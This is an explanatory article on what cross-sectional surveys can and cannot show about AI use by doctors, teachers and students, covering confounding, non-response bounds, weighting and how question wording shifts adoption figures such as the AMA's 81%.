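# Cross-sectional surveys of AI use in medicine and education: what they can and cannot show about adoption and effect

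## What a cross-sectional survey is and which questions it is asked to answer

A cross-sectional survey measures each person once, all at about the same time. Epidemiologists use the design to count how many people have a disease, and social scientists use it to describe what a population does or believes. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it has also become a common way to find out how many doctors, teachers and students use artificial intelligence (AI), and what they think it does for them. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK used AI in at least one way. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) describes a short online survey of 1,005 UK general practitioners (GPs), 25% of whom had used generative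 AI, which produces text or images on request, in their clinical work.

Both percentages are estimates of prevalence, the share of a population that does or has something at a given time. Both are based on self-report, meaning what people say about their own behaviour, rather than on records of it.

Readers use survey figures like these to answer four questions: how common AI use is, whether it is rising, which people use it and which outcomes go along with it, and what it causes. One questionnaire often has to serve for all four, although they require very different amounts of outside knowledge. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) sorts the uses of data into description, prediction and causal inference, where causal inference means working out what would have happened had the world been different. Questions about prevalence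 and trends are descriptive. A link between AI use and exam results can also be a description, or the start of a prediction. Only the fourth question is causal, because answering it requires comparing what happened with something nobody observed.

### A table of 1,000 students

A hypothetical university surveys 1,000 of its students in March. Each student reports whether they have used AI for their studies this academic year and whether they passed the January exam.

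| | Passed | Failed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 420 | 180 | 600 | 70% |
| Did not use AI | 320 | 80 | 400 | 80% |
| All students | 740 | 260 | 1,000 | 74% |

The prevalence of AI use is 600/1,000, or 60%. The pass rate is 70% among users, 10 percentage points lower than the 80% among non-users.

Applying these two numbers to the whole university means assuming that the 1,000 students answered truthfully and resemble the students who did not take part. Selection, the process that determines who ends up in the data, biases the estimate when it depends on the thing being measured. For example, if AI users are more willing than others to fill in a form about AI, 60% is too high. But estimating prevalence and association does not require a theory of how AI affects learning, which is why the design suits these questions so well.

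The association may still be useful for prediction. A tutor who knows only that a student uses AI can put the chance of a pass at 70%, but cannot conclude that taking the AI away would raise it. Hernán and colleagues give the example of heart failure, where an earlier hospital stay helps to predict who will die, but nobody would suggest that hospitals stop admitting people to reduce deaths.

### Three stories behind the same table

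*AI lowers results.* Suppose that 80% of every group of students would have passed without AI, including 480 of the 600 users. Some users let a chatbot do the exercises that would have prepared them, and 60 of them failed as a result, so 420 passed.

*Weak students turn to AI.* Now suppose that AI has no effect on the exam. In January, 740 students pass and 260 fail. Those who failed look for help, and by March 180 of the 260 (69%) have used AI, compared with 420 of the 740 who passed (57%). The four cells of the table are the same as before. This is reverse causation, in which the outcome influences AI use instead of the other way round. The research primer *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer* gives a standard medical example: lung cancer can change a patient's taste for cigarettes, so a survey of current smoking habits might make smoking look protective.

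*A third factor affects both AI use and results.* Suppose again that AI has no effect on results, but that 440 of the students work long hours in paid jobs. They have less time to revise, and they use AI more often because it saves time.

| | Pass rate of AI users | Pass rate of non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Long paid hours | 216 of 360 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Few or no paid hours | 204 of 240 (85%) | 272 of 320 (85%) |
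| All students | 420 of 600 (70%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

Within each row of working hours, users and non-users do equally well. The 10-point gap appears only in the total, because 60% of users work long hours, compared with 20% of non-users. Paid work is a confounder, a third factor that affects both AI use and the outcome and so makes them correlate. It is a plausible example, because Stephenson and Armstrong found that 12% of students without a job had no interest in using AI tools, a significantly higher share than in any group of working students.

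The split table does not settle whether AI lowers results, and asking about more third factors would not be enough to settle it. The same numbers could appear in a table whose rows were labelled "little independent study" instead of "long paid hours". If the students who study little were like that before they ever used a chatbot, the reading is unchanged and AI is harmless. If using AI led them to study less, then AI lowers results by reducing study, and the split has hidden a real loss of 10 points. A questionnaire that measures AI use and study time together in March cannot show which came first. *Cross‐Sectional Studies*, a methods tutorial by Baumeister, Kocher and colleagues (2026), treats this as a central difficulty of the design.

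Hernán and colleagues describe a well-known case of the error. Smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight, and low birth weight is associated with infant death. Analysts who adjusted for birth weight found, oddly, that low-weight babies died less often if their mothers smoked.

Real surveys of AI use raise all of these possibilities. Blease and colleagues found that GPs whose employers had prohibited generative AI reported more use of it than those whose employers had not. Perhaps employers ban chatbots when they notice staff already using them, or perhaps users are more likely to find out the rules. Few would conclude that bans cause use. The group whose employers had prohibited AI was also small, at 35 of the 1,005 doctors.

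At a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, compared 56 staff who used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly with 70 who did not. The regular users scored 7.8 points lower on a 100-point scale of documentation burden, but they were also nine years younger on average, and more than half of them were doctors in training. When the researchers gave more weight to members of the two groups who resembled each other in age, profession, working hours and several other respects, the difference shrank to 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 12.1 points lower to 2.6 points higher, which is compatible with a modest benefit and with none. The researchers also note that trust in AI may lead people to use it, or regular use may lead them to trust it.

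### What other designs add

A repeated cross-section runs the same survey again later with different people, and is the natural way to find out whether AI use is rising. Blease and colleagues gave an identical questionnaire to independent samples of GPs in 2024 and 2025, and the share using AI went from 20% to 25%. Stephenson and Armstrong give 66%, 92% and 95% for students in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of their series, though a different organisation did the polling in 2024. Such comparisons assume that the samples, definitions and questions stayed comparable between rounds.

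Even where they did, the result describes the group, not any individual in it. The UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* explains that successive surveys can show how smoking levels among men and women have changed, but not how any given person's smoking has changed. The rise among GPs from 20% to 25% could mean that 5% of all GPs started using AI and nobody stopped, or equally that 15% started and 10% stopped, which would reflect much less well on the tools.

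A panel survey follows the same people and can separate these cases. It also helps identify causes, as Lipps (2021) shows in *Panel Surveys* with an invented example about unemployment. On a scale from 0 to 10, people in work have a wellbeing of 8 and people who have just lost their jobs have 6, so a cross-section suggests that unemployment lowers wellbeing by 2 points. A second cross-section a year later gives 7 and 5, which is the same gap. A panel shows that those who lost their jobs were at 8 beforehand, and that everybody's wellbeing was falling by 1 point in each round. Subtracting this common drop from their 2-point drop leaves an effect of 1 point, and the other point of the gap between the groups existed before anyone lost a job.

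The university could do the same if it had results from an exam a year earlier, before any of the 1,000 students used AI. If AI lowers results, the future users should have passed at about 80% then, like the others. If long paid hours explain the gap, and the students' jobs have not changed, the future users' pass rate should already have been 70%. But panels cost more, people drop out, and those who stay may change their answers because they have answered the questionnaire before. A confounder that changes over time, such as a student taking on a new job, can still bias the comparison.

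A randomised trial decides by chance who gets a tool, so weak students and students with jobs end up in both groups in similar numbers. With 500 of the university's students assigned to use AI, 500 assigned to do without, and all of them complying, about 350 of the AI group and 400 of the other group would pass if AI lowers results by 10 points for everyone. Under either of the other stories, about 370 would pass in each group. Hernán and colleagues explain that randomisation gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect of being assigned a treatment without detailed knowledge of everything else that matters, but that trials are often infeasible, too slow or unethical. Where nearly all students already use AI, it may be hard to form a group that really does without it. A trial also doesn't measure how many people outside it use the tool.

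### What a causal reading has to assume

Cross-sectional data can support a causal conclusion, but the assumptions are demanding. Reichenheim and Coutinho (2010), in *Measures and models for causal inference in cross-sectional studies*, list five conditions for studying the causes of disease in this way:

- The population is in a steady state, so that the sizes of the exposed and unexposed groups are constant over the study period.
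- People do not disappear from the two groups at different rates because of the outcome. Students who fail and leave before March would break this condition.
- The outcome lasts equally long in both groups.
- The outcome does not influence the exposure, which rules out reverse causation.
- The exposure came before the outcome, either by its nature or because the researchers collected dates carefully.

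The demand for a steady state sits badly with AI, whose users went from two-thirds of UK students to nearly all of them in two years. The condition about duration is easier to overlook. It does not matter for an exam, which is over in a day, but it matters for a lasting state such as burnout. If *I* is the yearly rate of new cases among those not yet affected and *D* is the average duration in years, prevalence in a steady state is

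P = (I × D) / (1 + I × D)

Suppose doctors with and without an ambient AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, burn out at the same rate of 0.1 a year. Without the scribe, burnout lasts two years and its prevalence is 0.2/1.2, or 17%. With the scribe, burnout lasts one year and its prevalence is 0.1/1.1, or 9%. A survey would find burnout a little over half as common among scribe users, although the software had only helped doctors recover sooner and had not prevented any cases.

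The analysis must also account for every important confounder, including those the survey didn't ask about, and selection alone must not have produced the association. Baumeister and colleagues describe early studies in which smoking seemed to protect against Covid-19. The participants were recruited from hospitals, and because both smoking-related disease and Covid-19 put people in hospital, this selection was probably enough to create the association.

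A causal reading is still possible, and the direction of a link is clear when a characteristic was fixed before any AI use began. Regular users of generative AI at the Romanian hospital were younger, for example, and using it cannot have changed their age. For attitudes, workload and grades, the data alone usually cannot show whether they or the AI use came first.

### What the design does well

Cross-sectional surveys are cheap and quick, and speed is valuable when the tools change within months. *Cross-sectional studies* (Figueiredo, Patino and Ferreira, 2025) also lists as an advantage that researchers can examine many exposures and outcomes at once. Blease and colleagues collected 1,005 responses in under three weeks, using a form that took three to five minutes and giving each doctor a £7.50 shopping voucher. The vouchers came to about £7,500, not including any charge from the survey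 platform.

Surveys can also capture AI use that no institution logs. A hospital can automatically log the use of software it has bought, but it will typically know much less about a doctor who consults a chatbot on a private phone. Among the GPs who used generative AI, 71% used ChatGPT, and 85% of all the GPs said their employer had not encouraged such tools. For *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed hospital doctors and other clinicians at a large academic hospital in the United States. They found that 36 of 54 respondents used AI in clinical work, although the hospital had endorsed none of it. Most of the 36 relied on OpenEvidence, a free tool for medical professionals. The researchers also asked the 18 non-users for their reasons, which a usage log would not record. Of these, 14 preferred other resources, such as the literature database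 PubMed, and 7 doubted AI's accuracy.

Surveys can measure attitudes, which leave few other traces. *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* covers the 2024 round of the GP survey, in which 80% of the doctors wanted more training in these tools and 55% thought that AI could increase inequities. Surveys can also readily show unequal use if they ask about respondents' backgrounds. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 59% of students from better-off households, as judged by the chief earner's occupation, used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of other students. They also found gaps of six or seven percentage points for data analysis and writing code. They could not explain the difference, but noted that ChatGPT has a free version, so cost is unlikely to be the full explanation.

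A fairly small number of people can represent a whole profession or age group if researchers choose them well. The PISA 2025 study of 15-year-olds relies on this principle, and the American Medical Association aims for something similar in its survey of physicians. The surest way to do this is to draw a random sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Many surveys of AI use do not meet this standard. Bagla and colleagues invited all 70 clinicians in their group and 77% responded, but they still think their figure of two-thirds for AI use is probably too high, because people who do not use AI had less reason to answer.

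## Judging who answered: sampling and non-response

Bagla and colleagues invited 70 clinicians to their survey. Of the 54 who answered, 36, or two-thirds, used AI. If none of the 16 who did not answer used AI, the true share in the group was 36/70, or 51%. If all of them did, it was 52/70, or 74%. Few surveys of AI use allow such a narrow range, because few researchers know exactly whom they invited and also hear from most of them.

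Selection can bias a survey's results at each step from defining the population to analysing the answers, so it helps to check the steps in order. The target population is everyone the researchers want to describe. The sampling frame is the list or channel from which they draw the people they invite. Only some of those invited answer, and the researchers may then compare the respondents with the population and adjust the results by weighting.

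### Population, frame and invitation

Headlines often describe a wider population than the survey's sampling frame covers. When an academic health system gave its clinicians access to an ambient AI scribe, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* surveyed only those who had used it at least once. The results can describe users' experience but not clinicians' general opinion of scribes, because the frame excluded anyone who rejected the software without trying it. Only 22.1% of the users responded, and the researchers suspected that enthusiasts were more likely to do so.

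*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 UK GPs about AI scribes. It recruited them through Doctors.net.uk, a professional network to which about two-thirds of the country's registered doctors belong, so the other third could not take part. The researchers e-mailed 2,855 GPs, of whom 1,776 opened the message, 676 clicked on the link and 601 finished the questionnaire, a response rate of 21%. Nearly nine in ten of those who clicked finished, so most of the self-selection happened before anyone saw a question. The other 402 GPs came through an advertisement on the network's home page. Their response rate is unknown because the researchers did not know how many people saw the advertisement.

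The team used stratified random sampling, drawing doctors at random within each region. They still call the result a convenience sample because the doctors chose whether to take part.

The wording and number of invitations also affect who answers. If the subject line mentions AI, interest in AI can affect who opens the message. Including a few AI questions in a general survey of working conditions avoids much of this problem. *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence* (Shy, Baloescu and colleagues, 2025) used the membership of the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) as its sampling frame. The team e-mailed all members, promoted the survey at ACEP's annual conference and sent extra reminders to members of 32 committees and sections. Doctors who sit on committees and go to conferences therefore had more chances to answer than their colleagues.

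### What the margin of error covers

For a random sample of *n* people, a share *p* of whom use AI, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 2,021 US adults about their use of AI. The margin of error is largest when the proportion *p* is 0.5, where the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/2,021) = 0.022, or the 2.2 percentage points that Ipsos (2026) reports. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

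The margin of error covers only chance variation in which people a random draw picks. If researchers repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share, provided everyone drawn took part and answered truthfully. The formula does not account for people who are missing from the sampling frame or who ignore the invitation.

The formula for the margin of error gives a result even when the sample isn't random. Of the 658 emergency physicians, 61% used at least some AI tools in their clinical work, and the formula gives a margin of 3.7 points. But these doctors weren't drawn at random, so we can learn very little about the profession from that margin. In the scribe survey, Blease and colleagues found that 14% of the GPs used an AI scribe, with a confidence interval from 12% to 16%. They explain that such intervals describe the precision of sample estimates, not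 prevalence in the population.

### The size of non-response bias

Let *r* be the response rate, *p* the share of respondents who use AI and *q* the share of non-respondents who do. The true share among everyone invited is

P = rp + (1 − r)q

Subtracting this from the observed share *p* gives the non-response bias:

bias = p − P = (1 − r) × (p − q)

Readers cannot judge a survey's non-response bias from its response rate alone, because the bias is the share of people who did not respond times the gap between respondents and non-respondents. With a 77% response rate and a gap of 30 percentage points, the bias is 0.23 × 30, or about 7 points. With a 10% response rate and a gap of 3 points, the bias is 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 points.

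A response rate also doesn't show the direction of any bias. Enthusiasts seem likely to answer a survey about AI, but Shy and colleagues point out that doctors worried about its effects may also have been keener to answer. In *Nurses’ Intention to Integrate AI Into Their Practice*, a Canadian survey with a response rate of 10%, only 27 of 307 nurses used AI, so their use of AI probably wasn't what made them respond.

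The difficulty is that *q* is unknown. It must lie between 0 and 1, however, and putting these two values into the equation gives worst-case bounds:

rp ≤ P ≤ rp + (1 − r)

Dominitz and Manski (2024) apply these bounds to election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. The distance between the bounds is 1 − *r*, the share of people who did not respond.

Stoiacovici and colleagues invited 315 professionals at the hospital in Timișoara and got back 145 questionnaires, or 46%. They report that 44.4% of respondents used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly. The share among all invited staff could be anywhere from 20% (0.46 × 0.444 = 0.204), if none of the non-respondents were weekly users, to 74% (0.204 + 0.54 = 0.744), if all of them were. The researchers' 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from 36% to 53%.

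Even the range of 20% to 74% is slightly too narrow, because it counts 19 returned questionnaires that the team excluded. Those respondents were ineligible, left too much blank or failed attention checks. The 44.4% is 56 of the remaining 126 people, who make up 40% of those invited. With *r* = 0.40, the bounds are 18% and 78%.

For the emergency physicians, *r* is 0.018 and *p* is 0.61. The lower bound is 0.018 × 0.61 = 0.011 and the upper bound is 0.011 + 0.982 = 0.993. Without an assumption about the other 98% of members, the true share of the College using AI could be anywhere from 1.1% to 99.3%.

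More respondents would not help unless the response rate also rose. Dominitz and Manski show this by adding chance and bias together. They assume that a pollster knows nothing about non-respondents and reports the midpoint of the bounds, which for the Romanian hospital is 48%. The "total margin of error" is then the square root of the largest possible mean squared error:

total margin of error = ½ × √(r²/n + (1 − r)²)

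With *r* = 0.40 and *n* = 126, this comes to 30.05 percentage points. With a thousand times as many respondents and the same response rate, it is 30.00, because only the first term under the root shrinks as the sample grows, and that term was already small. A survey of 95,000 US students has a conventional margin of error of 0.3 points, but if AI users were more willing to answer, its expected result is no closer to the truth than that of a survey of 950 students recruited the same way.

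### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

It is implausible that all the non-respondents in Timișoara use AI every week, or that none of them do. Election polls also suggest that the worst case is far from typical. Dominitz and Manski describe a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024 in which callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 took part, a response rate of 1.4%. The published margin of error was 2.8 points, while the formula for the total margin of error gives 49. Polls do miss election results by more than their published margins, but usually by only a few points.

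This is a good reason not to treat the bounds as a forecast. But the comparison with elections is a little too comforting. Pollsters regularly learn the true result and can correct their methods, whereas there is no official count of doctors who use chatbots. Not answering a survey about AI is probably also more closely related to AI use than not answering an election poll is to candidate preference.

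A better approach is to replace the extreme values of *q* with defensible ones, as Dominitz and Manski do when a pollster has partial knowledge of non-respondents. If *q* lies between *a* and *b*, the true share lies between rp + (1 − r)a and rp + (1 − r)b. If non-respondents are at least half as likely as respondents to use AI, but no more likely, the range narrows from 18–78% to 31–44% for the Romanian hospital and from 1–99% to 31–61% for the emergency physicians.

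The second range comes almost entirely from the assumption, since non-respondents make up 98% of the calculation. A reader who thinks non-respondents might be only a quarter as likely as respondents to use AI gets a lower limit of 16%, and the survey can't show which assumption is right. The worst-case bounds are useful because they show how far the data alone can narrow the estimate.

Following up non-respondents can supply some of the missing data. Suppose the Romanian researchers had picked 40 of the 189 people missing from their analysis at random and telephoned them with a single question. If 32 had answered and 8 of them were regular users, between 8 and 16 of the 40 would be regular users, depending on the 8 who still did not answer. Assuming that 20% to 40% of the 189 were regular users, instead of 0% to 100%, gives a range of 30% to 42% for the whole staff. A sample of 40 is small,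 so chance would add some uncertainty, but a few hours of telephoning would have removed most of the original range.

A cheaper method is to compare early with late respondents, on the theory that people who need several reminders resemble those who never answer. *Mapping the Evolving AI Preferences and Care Needs in Orthopedic Transitional Care* compared 564 early respondents with 188 late ones and found that 80.3% of each group were willing to use AI systems. This is mildly reassuring, but the late respondents did eventually answer, and the researchers call them only a proxy for people who did not.

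### Comparing respondents with the population, and weighting

If researchers know something about everyone they invited, they can check whether the respondents resemble the whole group. Stoiacovici and colleagues used staff records to compare professions. The response rate ranged from 37.5% among nurses to 56.1% among public health specialists, but the mix of professions in the final sample did not differ significantly from that of the invited staff. The researchers had no other information about non-respondents.

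Weighting corrects differences of this kind. Each respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Doctors in training, for example, were 23.5% of the invited staff and 28.6% of the final sample, so each gets a weight of 0.82. Nurses were 35.6% of the invited staff and also 28.6% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 1.24. Since 81% of the doctors in training and only 25% of the nurses were regular users, the estimated share of regular users should fall. Weighting all four professions lowers it from 44.4% to 41.6%.

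Weighting by profession corrects the mix of professions, but it assumes that the nurses who answered resemble the nurses who didn't. If interest in AI determines who responds within each profession, weighting cannot remove the bias. For example, half the members of a hypothetical association of 1,000 doctors are under 45. Of these, 60% use AI, compared with 20% of the older half, so the true share of AI users is 40%.

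| What determines response | AI users among respondents under 45 | AI users among respondents 45 and over | Unweighted result | Result weighted by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age: 40% of younger and 10% of older doctors answer | 120 of 200 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 52% | 40% |
| AI use: 40% of users and 10% of non-users answer | 120 of 140 (86%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 73% | 68% |

In the first case, weighting by age recovers the true share exactly. In the second, it moves the estimate by only 5 of the 33 points needed, because users are over-represented within both age groups. Weighting by specialty, sex or region would have the same problem. Researchers would need to weight by a variable that is closely tied to AI use and whose population total they know, such as whether staff have an active account for the hospital's own chatbot. Dominitz and Manski cite earlier work showing that conventional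 weighting can make the bias worse.

The population figures may be poor. Shy and colleagues found that doctors in training were 9% of their respondents but 25% of the College's members. They concluded that they could not make a meaningful comparison on race and ethnicity, because 52% of the membership fell under "other" or had given no answer. In the UK scribe survey, the sample matched the national medical register by region but had too few women. A match on one characteristic is weak evidence of a match on another, and even weaker evidence of a match on AI use, which no register records.

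### What different frames allow

Bagla and colleagues tried to survey every member of one group of 70 hospitalists, clinicians who look after hospital inpatients. They drew no random sample, so a margin of sampling error for these 70 people would be meaningless, and the only people missing are the 16 who did not answer. If their figure is too high, as they suspect, the true share was between 51% and 67%. This range applies only to that small group, and hospitalists at another hospital might have quite different habits.

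*Physician Perceptions of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* reports a similar result from a sample of similar size, with 71.2% of 52 physicians at a US hospital system using at least one AI tool. But the researchers used convenience and snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation on to people they know, and AI users may well pass it on to other AI users. The number of people who did not respond is known only for the census.

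Doximity, a US network for medical professionals, can reach far more doctors, as it says its members include over 85% of the country's physicians. It surveyed 3,151 of them in 15 specialties, which did not include emergency medicine, radiology or anaesthesiology, and reports that 54% used AI in their practice. The company gives neither the number of invitations nor a response rate, so outsiders cannot calculate bounds for non-response. The 54% also combines two rounds of the survey, with 47% in spring 2025 and 63% the following winter, so it describes neither period. Doximity states that its sample is not population-based and that the findings may not apply to physicians in general. It also has a commercial interest in the subject because it offers its own AI tools, although physicians did not need to have used them to take part.

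Surveys that recruit through social media usually have no list of the people who could have responded. Johnson, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, recruited 278 people through LinkedIn, university posters, newsletters and direct contact with clinics. Of these, 43.5% used AI daily for administrative or other supporting tasks. Nobody knows how many clinicians saw the posts but did not respond. Women made up 58% of the sample but over 80% of Australia's psychologists, mental health occupational therapists and accredited mental health social workers. The researchers say that their percentages describe the people who responded and should not be read as prevalence. Even an unrepresentative sample can show which uses and worries exist, and the researchers' list of 12 tasks, from transcribing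 sessions to the clinicians' own emotional support, is useful for that purpose.

| Survey | Frame | People analysed | Share of those invited | AI use, as each survey defined it | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagla and colleagues | All hospitalists in one group | 54 | 77% | 67% | 51–74% |
| Stoiacovici and colleagues | Eligible staff at one hospital | 126 | 40% | 44% | 18–78% |
| Shy and colleagues | Members of a national medical association | 658 | 1.8% | 61% | 1–99% |
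| Doximity | Members of a professional platform | 3,151 | Not given | 54% | Not calculable |
| Johnson and colleagues | Social media, posters, newsletters and clinics | 278 | Unknown | 44% | Not calculable |

In surveys like the one behind the 95% figure for UK undergraduates, polling companies usually reach students through a commercial panel of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires for small payments. The company can set quotas for sex, subject or type of university and stop when each is full. This makes the sample resemble the student population on those characteristics, but quotas have the same weakness as weights. Panel members have also all chosen to answer questions online, and the most practised may take many of the places. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,500 people through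 Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. People with fewer than 100 earlier approved submissions were under-represented, even compared with Prolific's active members.

Ipsos conducted its US survey on a panel that recruits members by sampling addresses rather than by open sign-up, according to Epoch AI (2026), its partner in the project. People can therefore be selected even if they weren't looking for surveys to fill in, which makes the 2.2-point margin of error much easier to interpret. They can still decline to join the panel or to answer a particular survey, so non-response remains a problem.

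### Answers written by AI

A newer problem with paid online samples is that a chatbot may write some of the answers. Sehgal and colleagues linked donated ChatGPT histories to Prolific records and found that people had used ChatGPT for help in about 1% of submissions, with a few people accounting for most of that use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used small samples and suspected AI help from fewer than one in ten participants on Prolific, but from a large majority on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

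Estimates of the share of fully automated respondents vary more. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found very few outside Mechanical Turk and concluded that poor answers from humans were the larger problem. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded that study, and outside researchers cannot test its detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher rates, which vary widely between platforms. Contamination on the better platforms therefore currently seems too small to explain a high figure for AI use. A professional network that verifies doctors' identities should keep out most automated respondents, but it can't stop a real doctor from pasting in a chatbot's answer.

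### What a published survey should disclose

Two reporting checklists cover most of the information a reader needs. One, STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology), applies to observational research in general. Under STROBE, a report of a cross-sectional study should describe the setting, dates, eligibility criteria and method of selecting participants. It should also give the number of people at each stage, with reasons for non-participation, and discuss the likely direction and size of any bias. Stoiacovici and colleagues followed STROBE, and their account of who dropped out at each stage lets readers calculate bounds for both the 46% and 40% figures.

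CHERRIES (Checklist for Reporting Results of Internet E-Surveys) is more specific to online questionnaires. Authors should say whether the survey was open to anyone or only to invited people, how they advertised it, what they offered for taking part and how they prevented duplicate answers. They should also report how many people viewed the survey, agreed to take part and finished, and whether they weighted the results. Bagla and colleagues followed this checklist and report that they required a login, allowed one response per person, offered no payment and did not weight the results. They also disclose that their system stored only completed forms, so they cannot tell how many people opened the survey and gave up.

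Neither checklist sets a minimum response rate. A survey that hears from 2% of the people it invited can comply with both.

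## Judging what was counted as AI use, and whether years can be compared

The figure for AI use depends on the question, even in a perfect random sample of teachers. For its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Ipsos asked the same 545 US schoolteachers about AI in several ways in April and May 2026.

| What Ipsos counted | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| Has used AI to help with any work as a teacher | 62% |
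| Uses AI for preparation or administration at least one day a week | 53% |
| Works at a school that provides AI software for teachers | 44% |
| Has students who use AI in the classroom at least one day a week | 41% |
| Uses AI during lessons at least one day a week | 23% |
| Has used AI for grading or written feedback | 9% |
| Uses AI for preparation or administration five days a week | 8% |

A journalist could report almost any of these rows as "the share of teachers using AI", but they measure different things. The 62% has no time limit, so it includes teachers who tried a chatbot once in 2023. The 9% is the share of all teachers who had used AI for grading or feedback, calculated from a follow-up question in which 15% of users said they had (15% of 62%). The 44% measures whether schools provide software, which is different from whether teachers use AI. Some teachers may never open the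 software their school provides, and others may use a free chatbot at a school that provides nothing.

Other surveys show similar gaps. The American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) reports that 94% of educators in one US school district use AI in some capacity but only 56% use it regularly. Langreo's *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why* (2026) reports that 61% of US teachers used AI at least "a little" in 2025. The title refers to classrooms, but the article also describes the 61% as use in teachers' work. The figure more likely covers work of any kind, because it is close to Ipsos' figure for any work and far above its figure for lessons.

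### Periods, purposes and tools

The recall period is the stretch of time a question covers. Suppose 40% of doctors use AI every week and another 20% use it once a month. A question about the past year would give 60%, but a question about the past week would give about 45%, because only about a quarter of the monthly users would have used AI that week.

Counting only AI use for a particular purpose can change the result even more. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, surveyed high school students about the 2024–25 school year and found that 86% had used AI, but only 50% had used it for school-related reasons. The College Board's *High School Student Use of AI Is Surging* reports that 84% of high school students used generative AI for schoolwork. These two national figures measure roughly the same thing, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain the 34-point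 gap between them. Differences in wording, timing or samples could explain it, but a reader would need both questionnaires to find out. Wording is also central to a dispute about a cheating question in a survey of 95,000 US students.

Researchers also define "AI" differently. For a survey of US teachers in autumn 2023, the research organisation RAND used a broad definition that included virtual learning platforms with AI in them, as Prothero (2024) reports. A teacher could therefore count as an AI user without ever having opened a chatbot. The UK student survey behind the figure of 95% lists Grammarly, Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions among its examples of AI. The first edition of that survey, *Provide or punish?* (Freeman, 2024), found that 66% of undergraduates had used AI for some purpose since starting their studies, but only 30% had used it to generate text.

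The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, has surveyed physicians about AI three times. In August 2023, the AMA (2023) found that 38% had at least one of 15 listed AI uses in their practice. In the same questionnaire, 22% said they at least occasionally used ChatGPT or another commercially available language model professionally. The two questions counted different things as AI use. The latest round, the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (AMA, 2026), found that 77% of physicians used AI at least once a week outside work, but the question explicitly included AI-assisted internet search and customer service chatbots, which many people encounter without choosing to use AI.

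When AI is built into other software, people may not know whether they use it. In *Opportunities & Tensions*, Lozovatsky (2025) presents results from the AMA's 2024 survey round, which asked physicians how certain they were about whether they used AI in their practice. For clinical tools, 32% were certain that they did, 26% were certain that they did not, and 42% were unsure to some degree. For administrative tools, the unsure group was 54%. A yes-or-no question would have counted all of these unsure physicians as either users or non-users.

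### What a change of wording can do

A change to the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses shows how much wording can affect measured AI use. Until October 2025, the survey asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services". In November, the Bureau replaced this phrase with "any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), measured use had climbed gradually to about 10% under the old question and almost doubled to 17% under the new one. The jump came from the new wording rather than sudden adoption, since many firms already used AI for marketing, administration or finance, which the old question left out.

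The St. Louis Fed economists also compare the American question with a European one that lists eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition. They suspect that a general question with a few examples misses some use that a detailed list picks up. A list can remind people of things they would not have thought of as AI. This matters for the AMA and UK student surveys because both count anyone who ticks at least one item on a list.

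### How 72% became 81%

The AMA's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. The full report shows that the AMA reached 81% by adding two groups. Physicians marked which of 17 listed uses they currently incorporated into their practice, and 72% of those who answered marked at least one. Another 9% chose an option for doctors who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offers. The remaining 19% reported no use.

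The AMA defines explicit AI use in its methods description as naming at least one listed use, and treats uncertainty as a separate measure of awareness. It labels the 81% "any awareness or use" beside the chart, but presents the whole 81% as use in the press release and the report's summary.

The figure for 2024 has the same problem. *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025), an AMA news article, reports that 66% of physicians use AI. Lozovatsky's slides describe this 66% as physicians who currently use AI for at least one of 15 listed purposes. But the 2026 report splits the 66% into 48% who named a use and 18% who were uncertain.

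| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure for AI use | 38% | 66% | 81% |
| Named at least one use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Uncertain which uses the practice offers | No such option | 18% | 9% |
| No reported use | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| Number of uses listed | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Physicians in the calculation | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,342 |
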